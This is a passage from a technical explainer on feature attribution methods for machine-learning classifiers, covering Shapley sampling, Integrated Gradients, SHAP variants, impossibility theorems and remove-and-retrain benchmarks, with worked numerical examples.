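In the example, features 1 and 2 get half a point each, as they do under Integrated Gradients. The four axioms also determine the split between features 3 and 4, which get equal shares by symmetry even though only one of them is squared. The square has no effect because Shapley values use only two values of each feature, absent and actual, and the product is zero when either feature is absent. Integrated Gradients also uses the values in between, where the square does matter, and gives 0.667 and 1.333.

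Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, divide each feature's change into small steps and treat each step as a separate player in the Shapley calculation. With two steps per feature, feature 3 gets 0.833 and feature 4 gets 1.167. They show that the attributions approach those of Integrated Gradients as the steps become smaller.

They also identify the axioms that distinguish the methods. Under Shapley values, if raising a feature never lowers the score, it never lowers that feature's attribution either. Integrated Gradients guarantees that attributions are proportional to the features' values when the score depends only on the sum of the features and the reference input is zero. For the score (x1 + x2)³ at the input (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. A user with no preference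 between these two properties has little reason to prefer either method on principle.

### Sampling the orderings

The formula requires the score for every set of features. Four features have 16 sets, but 58 predictors have about 288 million billion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, programs average over a random sample of orderings. *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009), by Castro, Gómez and Tejada, developed this approach for games in general. Applied to a classifier, it works as follows:

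1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Set all of them to their replacement values and compute the score.
3. Restore the actual values one at a time in that order, and compute the score after each.
4. Credit each change in score to the feature just restored.
5. Repeat with new random orders and average each feature's credits.

For example, the order 3, 1, 4, 2 gives:

| Step | Input | Score (logit) | Change |
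|---|---|---|---|
| All features absent | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | – |
| Restore feature 3 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Restore feature 1 | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Restore feature 4 | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Restore feature 2 | (1, 1, 2, 1) | 3 | 0 |

This ordering credits the features with (1, 0, 0, 2), which is far from the exact values of (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1) but still adds up to 3. Every ordering gives this total, because the changes always sum to the difference between the first and last scores. With Integrated Gradients, users can sometimes tell from a wrong total that they took too few steps, but they can't use the total here to tell whether they sampled too few orderings.

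The error depends on how much a feature's credit varies between orderings. Feature 1 gets 1 point if it is added before feature 2 and 0 otherwise, each with probability one half, so its credit has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over 100 orderings then has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05. Feature 3 gets either 2 points or 0, which doubles the standard deviation to 1 and the standard error to 0.1. Halving these errors takes four times as many orderings.

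Even an error as small as 0.05 can create a ranking where none exists. Features 1 and 2 have equal Shapley values, but their estimates are equal only if each feature comes first in exactly 50 of the 100 orderings. This happens in about 8% of runs. In the rest, one of the two identical features ranks above the other by chance.

Each ordering of d features takes d + 1 runs of the model, as *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) explains, because the "after" score for one feature is also the "before" score for the next. A hundred orderings therefore take 500 runs for the four-feature classifier and 5,900 for one with 58 predictors. With four features, scoring all 16 sets would take fewer runs and give exact Shapley values.

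A better choice of orderings can reduce the error without extra computation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes antithetic sampling, which pairs each set with its complement. For an ordering, this means also using its reverse. In the example, the reverse of 3, 1, 4, 2 gives the features credits of (0, 1, 2, 0), and the average of the two orderings is exactly (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1). The average is exact only because no more than two features interact at a time. If three features entered the score as a product, the first and last in the ordering would share all the credit and the middle one would get none.

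Štrumbelj and Kononenko sample each feature separately. Their program draws a random ordering and a random record, fills in the absent features from that record, and runs the model with and without the feature. This takes two runs per feature and sample, nearly twice as many as walking through a whole ordering. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) describes how sampling features separately lets the program draw more samples for those whose credits vary most. The separate estimates then no longer add up exactly.

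The 2010 paper explains class probabilities and calculates that about 65,000 samples per feature are enough to bring 99% of attributions within 0.01 of their exact values, whatever the model. This worst case assumes a feature always changes the probability by 1, up or down. On small tables where the exact values were available, about a thousand samples per feature gave reasonably low errors. For most of the 23 datasets, an explanation with the 0.01 error took less than a minute on a laptop of the time, but it took more than an hour for one model on a heart-rhythm table with 279 features. The number of runs is a far greater obstacle with pixels.

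These experiments show that sampling converges to the Shapley values, but not that Shapley values are the right attributions. One reassuring case is a classifier that was allowed to overfit a table whose features had nothing to do with the labels. Several features still got clear attributions, which is correct because the model had learned to use them.

### Two ways of treating absent features

Zeros are only one way to represent an absent feature. Many programs average the score over values drawn from the training data, and there are two ways to draw them:

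- Independent removal takes the absent values from a random record, whatever the present values are. Papers also call this marginal or interventional.
- Conditional removal takes them only from records that agree with the present values.

Let x be the record being explained and X a random record. The first defines v(S) as the average of s over records that take the features in S from x and the rest from X. The second defines v(S) as the average of s(X) given that X matches x on every feature in S. The two give the same attributions if the features are independent, but features in medical records rarely are.

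Suppose that half the patients in the training data have the record (1, 1, 2, 1) and the other half have (0, 0, 0, 0), so that all four features are perfectly correlated. Suppose also that the table has a fifth column, a copy of feature 4 that the model never uses. The average logit is 1.5, so there are 1.5 points to divide for a patient with the first record:

| Removal | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Unused copy |
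|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under independent removal, the random record is all zeros half the time, which gives the earlier Shapley values. The other half of the time it matches the patient, so replacing features changes nothing. Under conditional removal, any single value determines the whole record, so the first feature added receives all 1.5 points. Each of the five features is equally likely to be first, including the one the model ignores.

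Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 patients, each with ten features, to predict how far diabetes would progress in a year. The model used only three of the features, but conditional removal gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. In an audit for discrimination, such an attribution could wrongly suggest that a model uses a protected characteristic. The nonzero attributions don't contradict the dummy axiom, because v depends on the data as well as the model, so a feature the model doesn't use can still change v. The axioms determine how to divide the score for a given v, but not which v to use. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many possible choices of v make the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is too strong, since the result holds for any one v, but it is a fair criticism of papers that cite the theorem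 without saying which v they use.

Independent removal has a different weakness, which is that it makes the model score records no patient has, such as (0, 0, 2, 0) in the example. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output on implausible combinations has little practical relevance and that the resulting attributions can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. *InstaSHAP* (2025) likewise argues that independent removal puts too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. Independent removal is still the right choice for someone who wants to know what the model computes, provided the model doesn't behave erratically on odd records. Conditional removal is better for learning what each value reveals about the prediction.

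Conditional removal is also much harder to carry out. With continuous measurements, a patient's record often shares no value with any other record in the data. All features then get equal attributions, as in the example, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi tried accepting approximate matches, but the attributions changed with the tolerance. Other researchers estimate the missing values with a second model, so the attributions depend on that model's quality as well as the classifier's. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a large model pretrained on tables for this.

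The same choice arises in occlusion. Zintgraf and colleagues compared replacement patches taken from the same place in other photographs with patches generated to fit the surrounding pixels. The generated, or conditional, patches gave maps that concentrated more on the object. Pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours received less attribution, even if the network used them, because the generated patch largely restores them. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) adds that the generator used only the patch's immediate surroundings.

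### The methods called SHAP

The name SHAP comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), in which Lundberg and Lee proposed Shapley values as a common standard for attribution. They defined them with conditional removal, but the calculation they suggested uses independent removal, as *shapr* points out. Benchmarks often write just "SHAP", which can refer to several algorithms besides sampling:

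- KernelSHAP scores a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients are the attributions. With four features, sets of one or three features get twice the weight of sets of two. If the regression includes every set, the result is exact. Like sampling, KernelSHAP works on any model, and it normally uses independent removal.
- TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly. It has two modes, one with independent removal and one that estimates conditional averages from the tree's own splits. Sarpong and Commey warn that the modes disagree when features are correlated.
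- DeepSHAP passes contributions backwards through a neural network, layer by layer, using the rules of DeepLIFT. It's fast, but in general only approximates Shapley values.
- GradientSHAP, like Expected Gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over reference inputs from the data. With zeros as the only reference, it would give features 3 and 4 the Integrated Gradients values of 0.667 and 1.333, not the Shapley values of 1 and 1.

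Sundararajan and Najmi show that DeepSHAP's attributions can depend on how a network arranges its calculation. Their argument also applies to x3·x4². If the network first squares feature 4 and then multiplies by feature 3, each feature gets 1 point. If it first multiplies feature 3 by feature 4 and then by feature 4 again, feature 3 gets 0.5 and feature 4 gets 1.5. The two networks compute the same score for every input. A benchmark result for DeepSHAP is therefore weak evidence about Shapley sampling, and vice versa.

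### The five methods compared

The results below are for the four-feature classifier. The score is the logit, and the reference input and replacement values are all zeros. The number of features is d.

| Method | Result | Access needed | Cost per prediction | Assumption about the model | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | (0, 0, 1, 4) | Gradients | 1 gradient evaluation | The slope at the input is informative, so the score isn't saturated | Features have comparable units |
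| Gradient times Input | (0, 0, 2, 4) | Gradients | 1 gradient evaluation | The slope stays the same between the input and zero | Zero means "nothing present" |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5, 0.667, 1.333) | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient evaluations | The score has no jumps along the line | The reference input is meaningful, and the model behaves sensibly on blends of it and the input |
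| Occlusion | (0, 0, 2, 2) | Scores only | 1 run, plus 1 per feature or patch | Features or patches are neither redundant nor interacting | The replacement value stands for absence |
| Shapley sampling | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1) | Scores only | d + 1 runs per ordering, often for hundreds of orderings or more | Any form, but its scores on partly replaced inputs must be meaningful | Absent values can come from a reference or independent draws, or a second model can estimate them from the present values |

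## When the methods agree, and what a proof says they cannot reveal

The five methods gave five different lists for the four-feature classifier, but the four that measure contribution gave the same amounts for the two-investment forecast. Ancona and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet compared such methods exhaustively. They worked out when the methods agree, then measured how much their results differ on trained networks.

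### Sensitivity-n

Their comparison began with the handwritten zero whose empty middle got high attributions from Integrated Gradients but not from occlusion. To test which map better matched the network's behaviour, they set pixels to zero one at a time, in the order each method ranked them. Following occlusion's ranking changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following Integrated Gradients' ranking had changed it more. A likely reason is that the pixels in the middle carry the same evidence, like features 1 and 2 of the four-feature classifier, so changing one has little effect on the score but changing several together has a large effect.

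The scaling of the images also matters. Ancona and colleagues scaled the digits so that the background is −1 and a full stroke is 1, so setting an empty pixel to zero turns it mid-grey. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients would have assigned zero attribution to the empty middle, because those pixels wouldn't differ from the reference.

To test the idea on more than one digit, they defined a property called Sensitivity-n, which is unrelated to sensitivity analysis. A method has it if, for every set S of n features,

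sum of the attributions in S = s(x) − s(x with every feature in S set to zero)

For n = 1, this is the definition of occlusion with zeros. When n is the total number of features, it is completeness with a reference input of zeros, which Integrated Gradients satisfies. Neither method satisfies it for pairs of features in the four-feature classifier, whose score is the logit:

| Features set to zero | Actual drop in score | Gradient times Input | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Exact Shapley values |
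|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, with 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.167 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4, with 1 or 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.833 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Occlusion's attributions are wrong for the redundant pair and the interacting pair, the only two cases that Integrated Gradients gets right. No other list of four attributions could be right in every case either. Removing feature 1 or feature 2 alone doesn't change the score, so n = 1 requires an attribution of 0 for each. Removing both lowers the score by 1, so n = 2 requires the same two attributions to add up to 1.

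This conflict can't arise in a linear model, where the score is a1·x1 + a2·x2 + … + b. Setting feature i to zero lowers the score by ai·xi no matter which other features are already zero, so the drop for any set of features is the sum of their individual drops. The methods also agree, since each gives feature i an attribution of ai·xi.

Ancona and colleagues prove that these methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly, at least on the inputs of the task. The proof wrongly assumes that every nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal changes the output by a different amount than the sum of the changes from removing each separately. For example, the score x1² + x2 is nonlinear, but its features don't interact. At the input (3, 1), occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give (9, 1), which correctly adds up to the change in score from removing any set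 of features, while Gradient times Input gives (18, 1). Linearity is therefore a condition for all the methods to agree, but occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling agree on any additive model, meaning a sum of separate functions of single features.

### The test on trained networks

Since trained networks are rarely linear, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each method satisfies the property. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual change in score. They averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset and varied n from one to about 80% of the features. The layer lists for the networks they trained show no final softmax, so the score for those networks appears to be the logit.

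The test covered four datasets:

- MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with eight networks: two architectures, each with four different activation functions.
- CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a convolutional network that was 80.5% accurate.
- ImageNet photographs, with Inception V3, a much larger network that classified 95.9% of the 1,000 test images correctly.
- IMDB film reviews, with a shallow network and a recurrent one (an LSTM), both 87.3% accurate. Here the features are words, and removing a word means setting all the numbers that represent it to zero.

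They left out sensitivity analysis because it discards the sign and so can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. They didn't test Shapley sampling.

Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. This decline is more informative than its perfect result at n = 1, which is no evidence in its favour because the test there repeats the method's own calculation. On the simpler models the correlation stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets, but Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients for effects involving many features together. Integrated Gradients' advantage on large sets is also partly built in, because completeness guarantees that its attributions add up to the total change in output.

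On the shallow text network, all the methods gave equivalent attributions, with nearly the highest possible correlation for almost every n. The network had learned to add up the words' contributions, each of which depended little on the other words. This agreement is a useful check on the mathematics, but it gives little reason to prefer any one method. On one of the digit networks, Gradient times Input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did, which suggests that the network's gradients change little as a single pixel goes to zero.

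On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of an attribution wrong, so a pixel that raised the score could appear as evidence against the class. Their heatmaps also looked noisy. The results on the small digit networks did not suggest a problem this large.

Correlation is a lenient measure because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the attributions. Over the six pairs in the four-feature example, it is 0.77 for occlusion, 0.70 for Gradient times Input and 0.56 for Integrated Gradients. Gradient times Input has a higher correlation than Integrated Gradients even though it predicts a drop of 6 for features 3 and 4, when the real drop is 2. The errors also matter when attributions need to be accurate in points of score, not just in the right proportions.

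### What agreement is worth

When several methods agree on a real model, how much that confirms depends on which methods they are. For example, consider min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) again, with zeros as the reference. Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients both give (1, 0), whereas occlusion gives (1, 1) and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). A network without biases can compute this function, and Hesse and colleagues prove that the first two methods agree on every input for such networks, however nonlinear the network is, so their agreement is not evidence that the features act separately.

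Laberge (2024), in a thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, expresses the methods in one framework and shows that when they all agree, their explanations match that of an additive model. Laberge therefore proposes aligning the methods instead of ranking them, since models on which they agree come close to having a correct explanation.

Even when the methods agree, they describe the model, not the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give nonzero importance to suppressors, such as the machine that took a blood reading. This happens even in linear models. Suppose a reading of 7 consists of 5 from the disease and 2 from the machine's offset, and the model's logit is the reading minus the offset. With a reference of zeros, the four contribution methods all give 7 to the reading and −2 to the offset. These values describe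 the model perfectly, but a doctor who took the −2 as a sign of health would be wrong.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats an attribution as a simple model, such as a linear one, that approximates the classifier around one input. It shows that eight methods can be described this way, including sensitivity analysis without the absolute value, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and KernelSHAP. They differ only in the neighbourhood where they approximate the classifier and in how they measure the approximation error.

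The first term of the four-feature score, min(x1 + x2, 1), shows how an explanation depends on the choice of neighbourhood. Near the input (1, 1) the term is flat, so a constant of 1 matches it exactly, and features 1 and 2 get zero attribution. At (0, 0) the same constant is off by 1. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* proves a general version of this, which it calls a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the worst error of the best simple model over all possible inputs. Every simple model then errs by at least d at some point, and any neighbourhood large enough to include that point contains the error. An explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must therefore fail in another, unless d is zero because the classifier is itself simple.

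### One attribution, opposite slopes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) that for moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method can fail to do better than random guessing when used to infer the model's behaviour near the input. Such methods include Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

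One feature is enough to see why. Suppose a model uses a single blood value x, the patient's value is 2 and the reference is 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(2) − f(0), whatever the score does on the way or beyond. Three possible logits all rise from 0 to 1 between those two points:

| Logit f(x) | Slope at x = 2 | Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley value | Gradient times Input |
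|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| min(x, 3 − x) | −1 | 1 | −2 |

If the patient's value goes up by 0.2, the logit rises by 0.1 in the first model, does not change in the second and falls by 0.2 in the third. All three models have the same prediction and the same complete attribution.

Suppose someone has to tell from the attribution whether raising the value raises the logit. If the attribution is 1, they answer "yes" with some probability p, which is 0 or 1 if they follow a fixed rule. They are right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the third, so their average accuracy over the two models is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. No other rule improves this average, because the attribution is the same for both models.

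Linearity, in a narrower sense than in the weighted-sum axiom, extends the argument to many features. Here it means that when the model is additive, each feature gets the attribution that the method would give its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has this property, and so do Shapley values with independent removal. Shapley values with conditional removal may not, as when an unused copy of feature 4 received 0.3 points. Completeness then fixes each feature's attribution at the change in its own function between the reference and the input. Any list of attributions can come from an additive model that slopes up near the input or from one that slopes down.

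The proof requires a class of models that includes functions that can bend between the reference and the input, as networks with enough units can. If the user knows that the model is linear, an attribution of 1 over a distance of 2 means a slope of 0.5 everywhere, and the impossibility result no longer applies. The proof also requires the reference to lie outside the neighbourhood in question. If the user wants to know how the output changes when the blood value drops from 2 to the reference value of 0, completeness gives the exact answer.

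Completeness and local behaviour conflict in an even simpler way. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers a score that is 1 when x1 is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose a method must give zero attribution to any feature that doesn't affect the score near the input. At x1 = 1, small changes to any feature don't change the score, so every attribution must be zero. But with a reference at x1 = −1, completeness requires the attributions to add up to 1, so no method can meet both requirements.

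Occlusion isn't complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. But on additive models it gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients and fails on the same pairs of models. Gradient times Input and the signed gradient do distinguish the three slopes. Sensitivity analysis usually drops the sign, so it gives 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the third, and a user can't tell that the 1 comes from a falling score.

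The theorem shows what can happen within a class of models, but not whether the scores of networks trained on patient records actually bend this way. A model whose score changes gradually may well have attributions that point in the right direction. Experiments are needed to measure how often attributions mislead in practice.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues studied two practical tasks. The first, recourse, is determining whether a person could get a better prediction by changing a certain feature, as when a rejected borrower wants to know what to change. The second is detecting a spurious feature, one that ought to be irrelevant but still affects the score. The four-feature classifier shows how a complete attribution can fail at the second task. With the average patient as the reference, feature 4 got an attribution of zero, although its derivative was the largest.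 If feature 4 had been a mark left by the scanner, the attribution would have failed to reveal its effect on the score.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) recommends defining the question exactly, then answering it by running the model on altered inputs. This simple approach can outperform many more complex attribution methods. That isn't surprising, since these runs directly measure the behavior in question, but it is a fair objection to using SHAP or Integrated Gradients as a substitute.

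Running 20,000 model evaluations on such queries is practical for a small model, though it is over three times the 5,900 runs that 100 Shapley orderings need on the falls table. Whether the queries find a change that alters the prediction depends on how rare such changes are. If one in a thousand possible changes would alter it, 20,000 random ones will almost certainly include one that does. If only one in 100,000 would, the queries will miss them all about 82% of the time. Changes to a single blood value are easy to cover, but joint changes to thousands of pixels are not, so the remedy works better for tables than for scans.

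Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, turned direct queries into a method for explaining credit decisions. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and many cite the features with the highest SHAP or similar scores. A feature's responsiveness score is instead the share of permitted changes to that feature alone that would get the applicant accepted.

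In the worked example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the number of loans to two or zero would lead to approval, but reducing it to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor is the only possible change to that feature and would lead to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it at will.

In a starker case, a model trained on real credit records rejected an applicant whose four features with the largest SHAP attributions were all either impossible or useless to change. Only monthly income and having multiple credit lines could have reversed the decision, and neither was among the four. The SHAP attributions may still have correctly explained why the score was low, but they did not show the applicant how to get approved.

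Responsiveness scores also have a limitation, which Cheon and colleagues acknowledge. If every feature scores zero, the scores don't show whether nothing can change the prediction or the applicant has to change two features at once. Features 1 and 2 of the four-feature classifier are such a pair, because lowering only one of them doesn't change the prediction.

### Replies and later theorems

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replied that the theorem relies on complicated functions with many bends, and that attribution already fails on far simpler ones. Its own proof needs only one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the score to groups of features instead. In the running example, giving 1 point to features 1 and 2 together and 2 points to features 3 and 4 together predicts the drop correctly whichever group is removed. The groups are hard to find, however, because they are visible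 in a formula but not in a trained network. *Sum-of-Parts* also says that Bilodeau and colleagues give no clear suggestions for what to do next. That seems a little harsh, since they advise querying the model, although a query doesn't produce an attribution.

Another way to avoid the theorem's limits is to give up its two conditions, completeness and linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, meets neither in the theorem's sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The method learns scores that matter only relative to each other. Adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing the method computes, so their sum carries no information. Falling outside the theorem is not evidence of quality, since random scores would fall outside it too.

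That proof does not cover gradients either, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a related result that does, in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. From all the models a user considers possible, they take the set that gives the observed prediction and the subset that also gives the observed attribution. To compare the two, they label random points +1 or −1 by coin toss and measure how closely the best model in each can match the labels. The attribution counts as informative if the subset matches them less closely on average, because the user has then learned something about the model as a whole.

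If the model can be any differentiable function with scores between −1 and 1, the gradient is never informative. Any such function can be changed to have a prescribed slope in a tiny region around the input without changing its values at the other points. Even when a model is nearly linear apart from small, steep ripples, its slope at one point describes only the ripple. The gradient becomes informative once there are limits on how steep the function is and how fast its slope changes.

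The result for SHAP is more surprising, because Shapley values depend on scores far from the input. They are informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. A deep tree can fit the random labels inside leaves so small that the labels don't show up in the Shapley values. The same holds for additive models built from deep trees, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, so an attribution can be correct for one patient but uninformative about another.

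Günther and colleagues conclude that current attributions are meaningless for audits and regulation unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the attributions are stable around the input. This is sound for an auditor who wants to know how a model treats people in general, but too strong for a doctor who asks how one patient's score differs from the reference, because a complete attribution does show that. Günther and colleagues prove nothing about Integrated Gradients, which they expect might behave differently because its path crosses a larger region.

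All these results assume a fixed model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines retraining with a different random seed. If two features are interchangeable and strongly correlated, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second, with almost the same accuracy. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then reverse between the runs. If it stays the same, it is either wrong about one of the models or leaves the order of the two features unspecified.

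## Removing features and retraining the model, from MNIST to ImageNet

Most experiments that test attributions on trained networks remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops. Some leave the model unchanged and others retrain it on the modified inputs, and this choice can reverse whether a method appears to work well.

### Deletion and insertion tests

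Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests for comparing their own attribution method with others. The deletion test works as follows for one image:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few with a constant value and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

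If the attribution is faithful, the probability should drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Here the probability should rise early, so a larger area is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for the insertion test because an oval patch of original pixels on a plain canvas can make a network predict "balloon". Blurring reduces this problem by creating fewer sharp edges. They kept a constant replacement value for the deletion test because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

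Both tests use only the order of the attributions, not their sizes. On the four-feature classifier, all five methods rank features 3 and 4 above features 1 and 2, so they get identical results despite their different numbers. The table compares their order with one that puts feature 3 last. It uses the logit as the score and zeros as replacement values:

| Order | Logit during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Logit during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
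|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.125 | 0, 0, 2, 3, 3 | 1.625 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 | 0.875 |

The second order scores best on the deletion test, although the product depends on feature 3 as much as on feature 4. Once feature 4 has been removed, removing feature 3 changes nothing, so leaving feature 3 until last improves the score. The same order scores worse on the insertion test, which is a good reason to run both tests.

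### ROAR: remove and retrain

In these tests, a network may fail because a damaged image is unlike its training data, not because the image lacks information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect with ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop occurred because the original network had not been trained on such images.

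ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", computes an attribution for every training and test image, then replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average value of each colour channel. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. ROAR rates an attribution method higher when accuracy drops more.

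They first checked ROAR on an artificial table with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. When they removed features without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained it, accuracy held steady until they began removing the useful features.

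The main experiment covered 18 attribution variants on ImageNet and on photographs of birds and food. It required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than removing pixels at random, on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

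Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared adds noise to the image several times, squares each resulting attribution and averages the squares. VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy attributions. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages them without squaring, was no better than random.

Hooker and colleagues ranked the derivatives with their signs, so this result does not cover gradients in general, although it is often read that way. Sensitivity analysis ranks derivatives by absolute value, which gives the same order as squaring them. The squared versions of all three basic methods did slightly better than random.

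ROAR can also underrate a correct attribution if the data contain redundant features. Suppose the original model relies mainly on feature 4 of a table and ignores another column that duplicates it. An attribution that ranks feature 4 first is correct, but a model retrained without feature 4 can use the duplicate and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this limit and recommended measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, since it should drop sharply once the last copy is gone.

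### What a network can learn from the gaps

The shape of the removed region can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only maps of which pixels an attribution had selected, without any pixel values. With maps from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

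When removed pixels are replaced with a constant value, a retrained network can easily detect where they were. This raises its accuracy, which lowers an attribution's score when the test removes the top pixels and raises it when the test keeps them. Smoothed Integrated Gradients ranked last of four variants in the first test and first in the second. The tests no longer contradicted each other when the replacement values were less conspicuous.

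The random control in ROAR is also less demanding than it seems, because scattered gaps leave most objects recognisable. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90% of each image in a set of bird photographs, using two random methods that took no information from the model. Retrained networks still reached 62% accuracy when the images had lost random pixels, but only 5.3% when they had lost a single random block.

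Attributions that form solid patches therefore have an advantage. Song and colleagues blurred existing attribution maps and retrained networks on the resulting images. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet average accuracy fell in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as an improvement under ROAR. The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may partly reflect this bias, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

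### Negative attributions leak the label

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025; AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues blame ROAR's poor results mainly on negative attributions. A pixel gets a negative attribution if it counts as evidence for another class. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so those with negative attributions stay in the image longest and can become more informative than before.

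For example, suppose ten digits are equally common, and a certain stroke appears in 30% of the images of digit A, 90% of the images of digit B and no others. An image with the stroke is an A only 25% of the time. In images of B, the stroke has a high positive attribution, so ROAR removes it. In images of A, it is evidence for B and has a negative attribution, so it stays. After the removal, every image that still has the stroke is an A, and a retrained network can learn this.

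Cai and colleagues prove a general version for features that carry more information about the other class than about the correct one. This can't happen with only two classes, because any feature is equally informative about both. If A and B were the only digits, guessing from the stroke alone would be right 80% of the time before the removal and 65% after. The stroke would still reveal some information about the label, but the argument is weaker for the many medical classifiers that only separate healthy from ill.

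If the score is the class probability, a pixel can have a negative attribution even when it raises the logit of the correct class. Suppose three classes have equal logits, and a pixel adds 1 to the logit of the correct class and 2 to the logit of another. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.33 to 0.24. Parts of the correct object can therefore get negative attributions even when the method makes no error. Cai and colleagues use the probability in their formulas, so this effect can occur in their own tests.

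Their remedy is to keep the pixels with the highest attributions and remove the rest. The table shows the accuracy of networks retrained from scratch with only 10% of the pixels left:

| Dataset | Random 10% left | Lowest 10% by Integrated Gradients left (ROAR) | Highest 10% by Integrated Gradients left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL10 | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

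On the first two datasets, the pixels with the lowest attributions were almost as useful as those with the highest, and far more useful than random ones. This is strong evidence that negative attributions matter for ROAR, though the shape of the gaps may also contribute. On STL10, another set of photographs, the pixels with the lowest attributions were no more useful than random ones.
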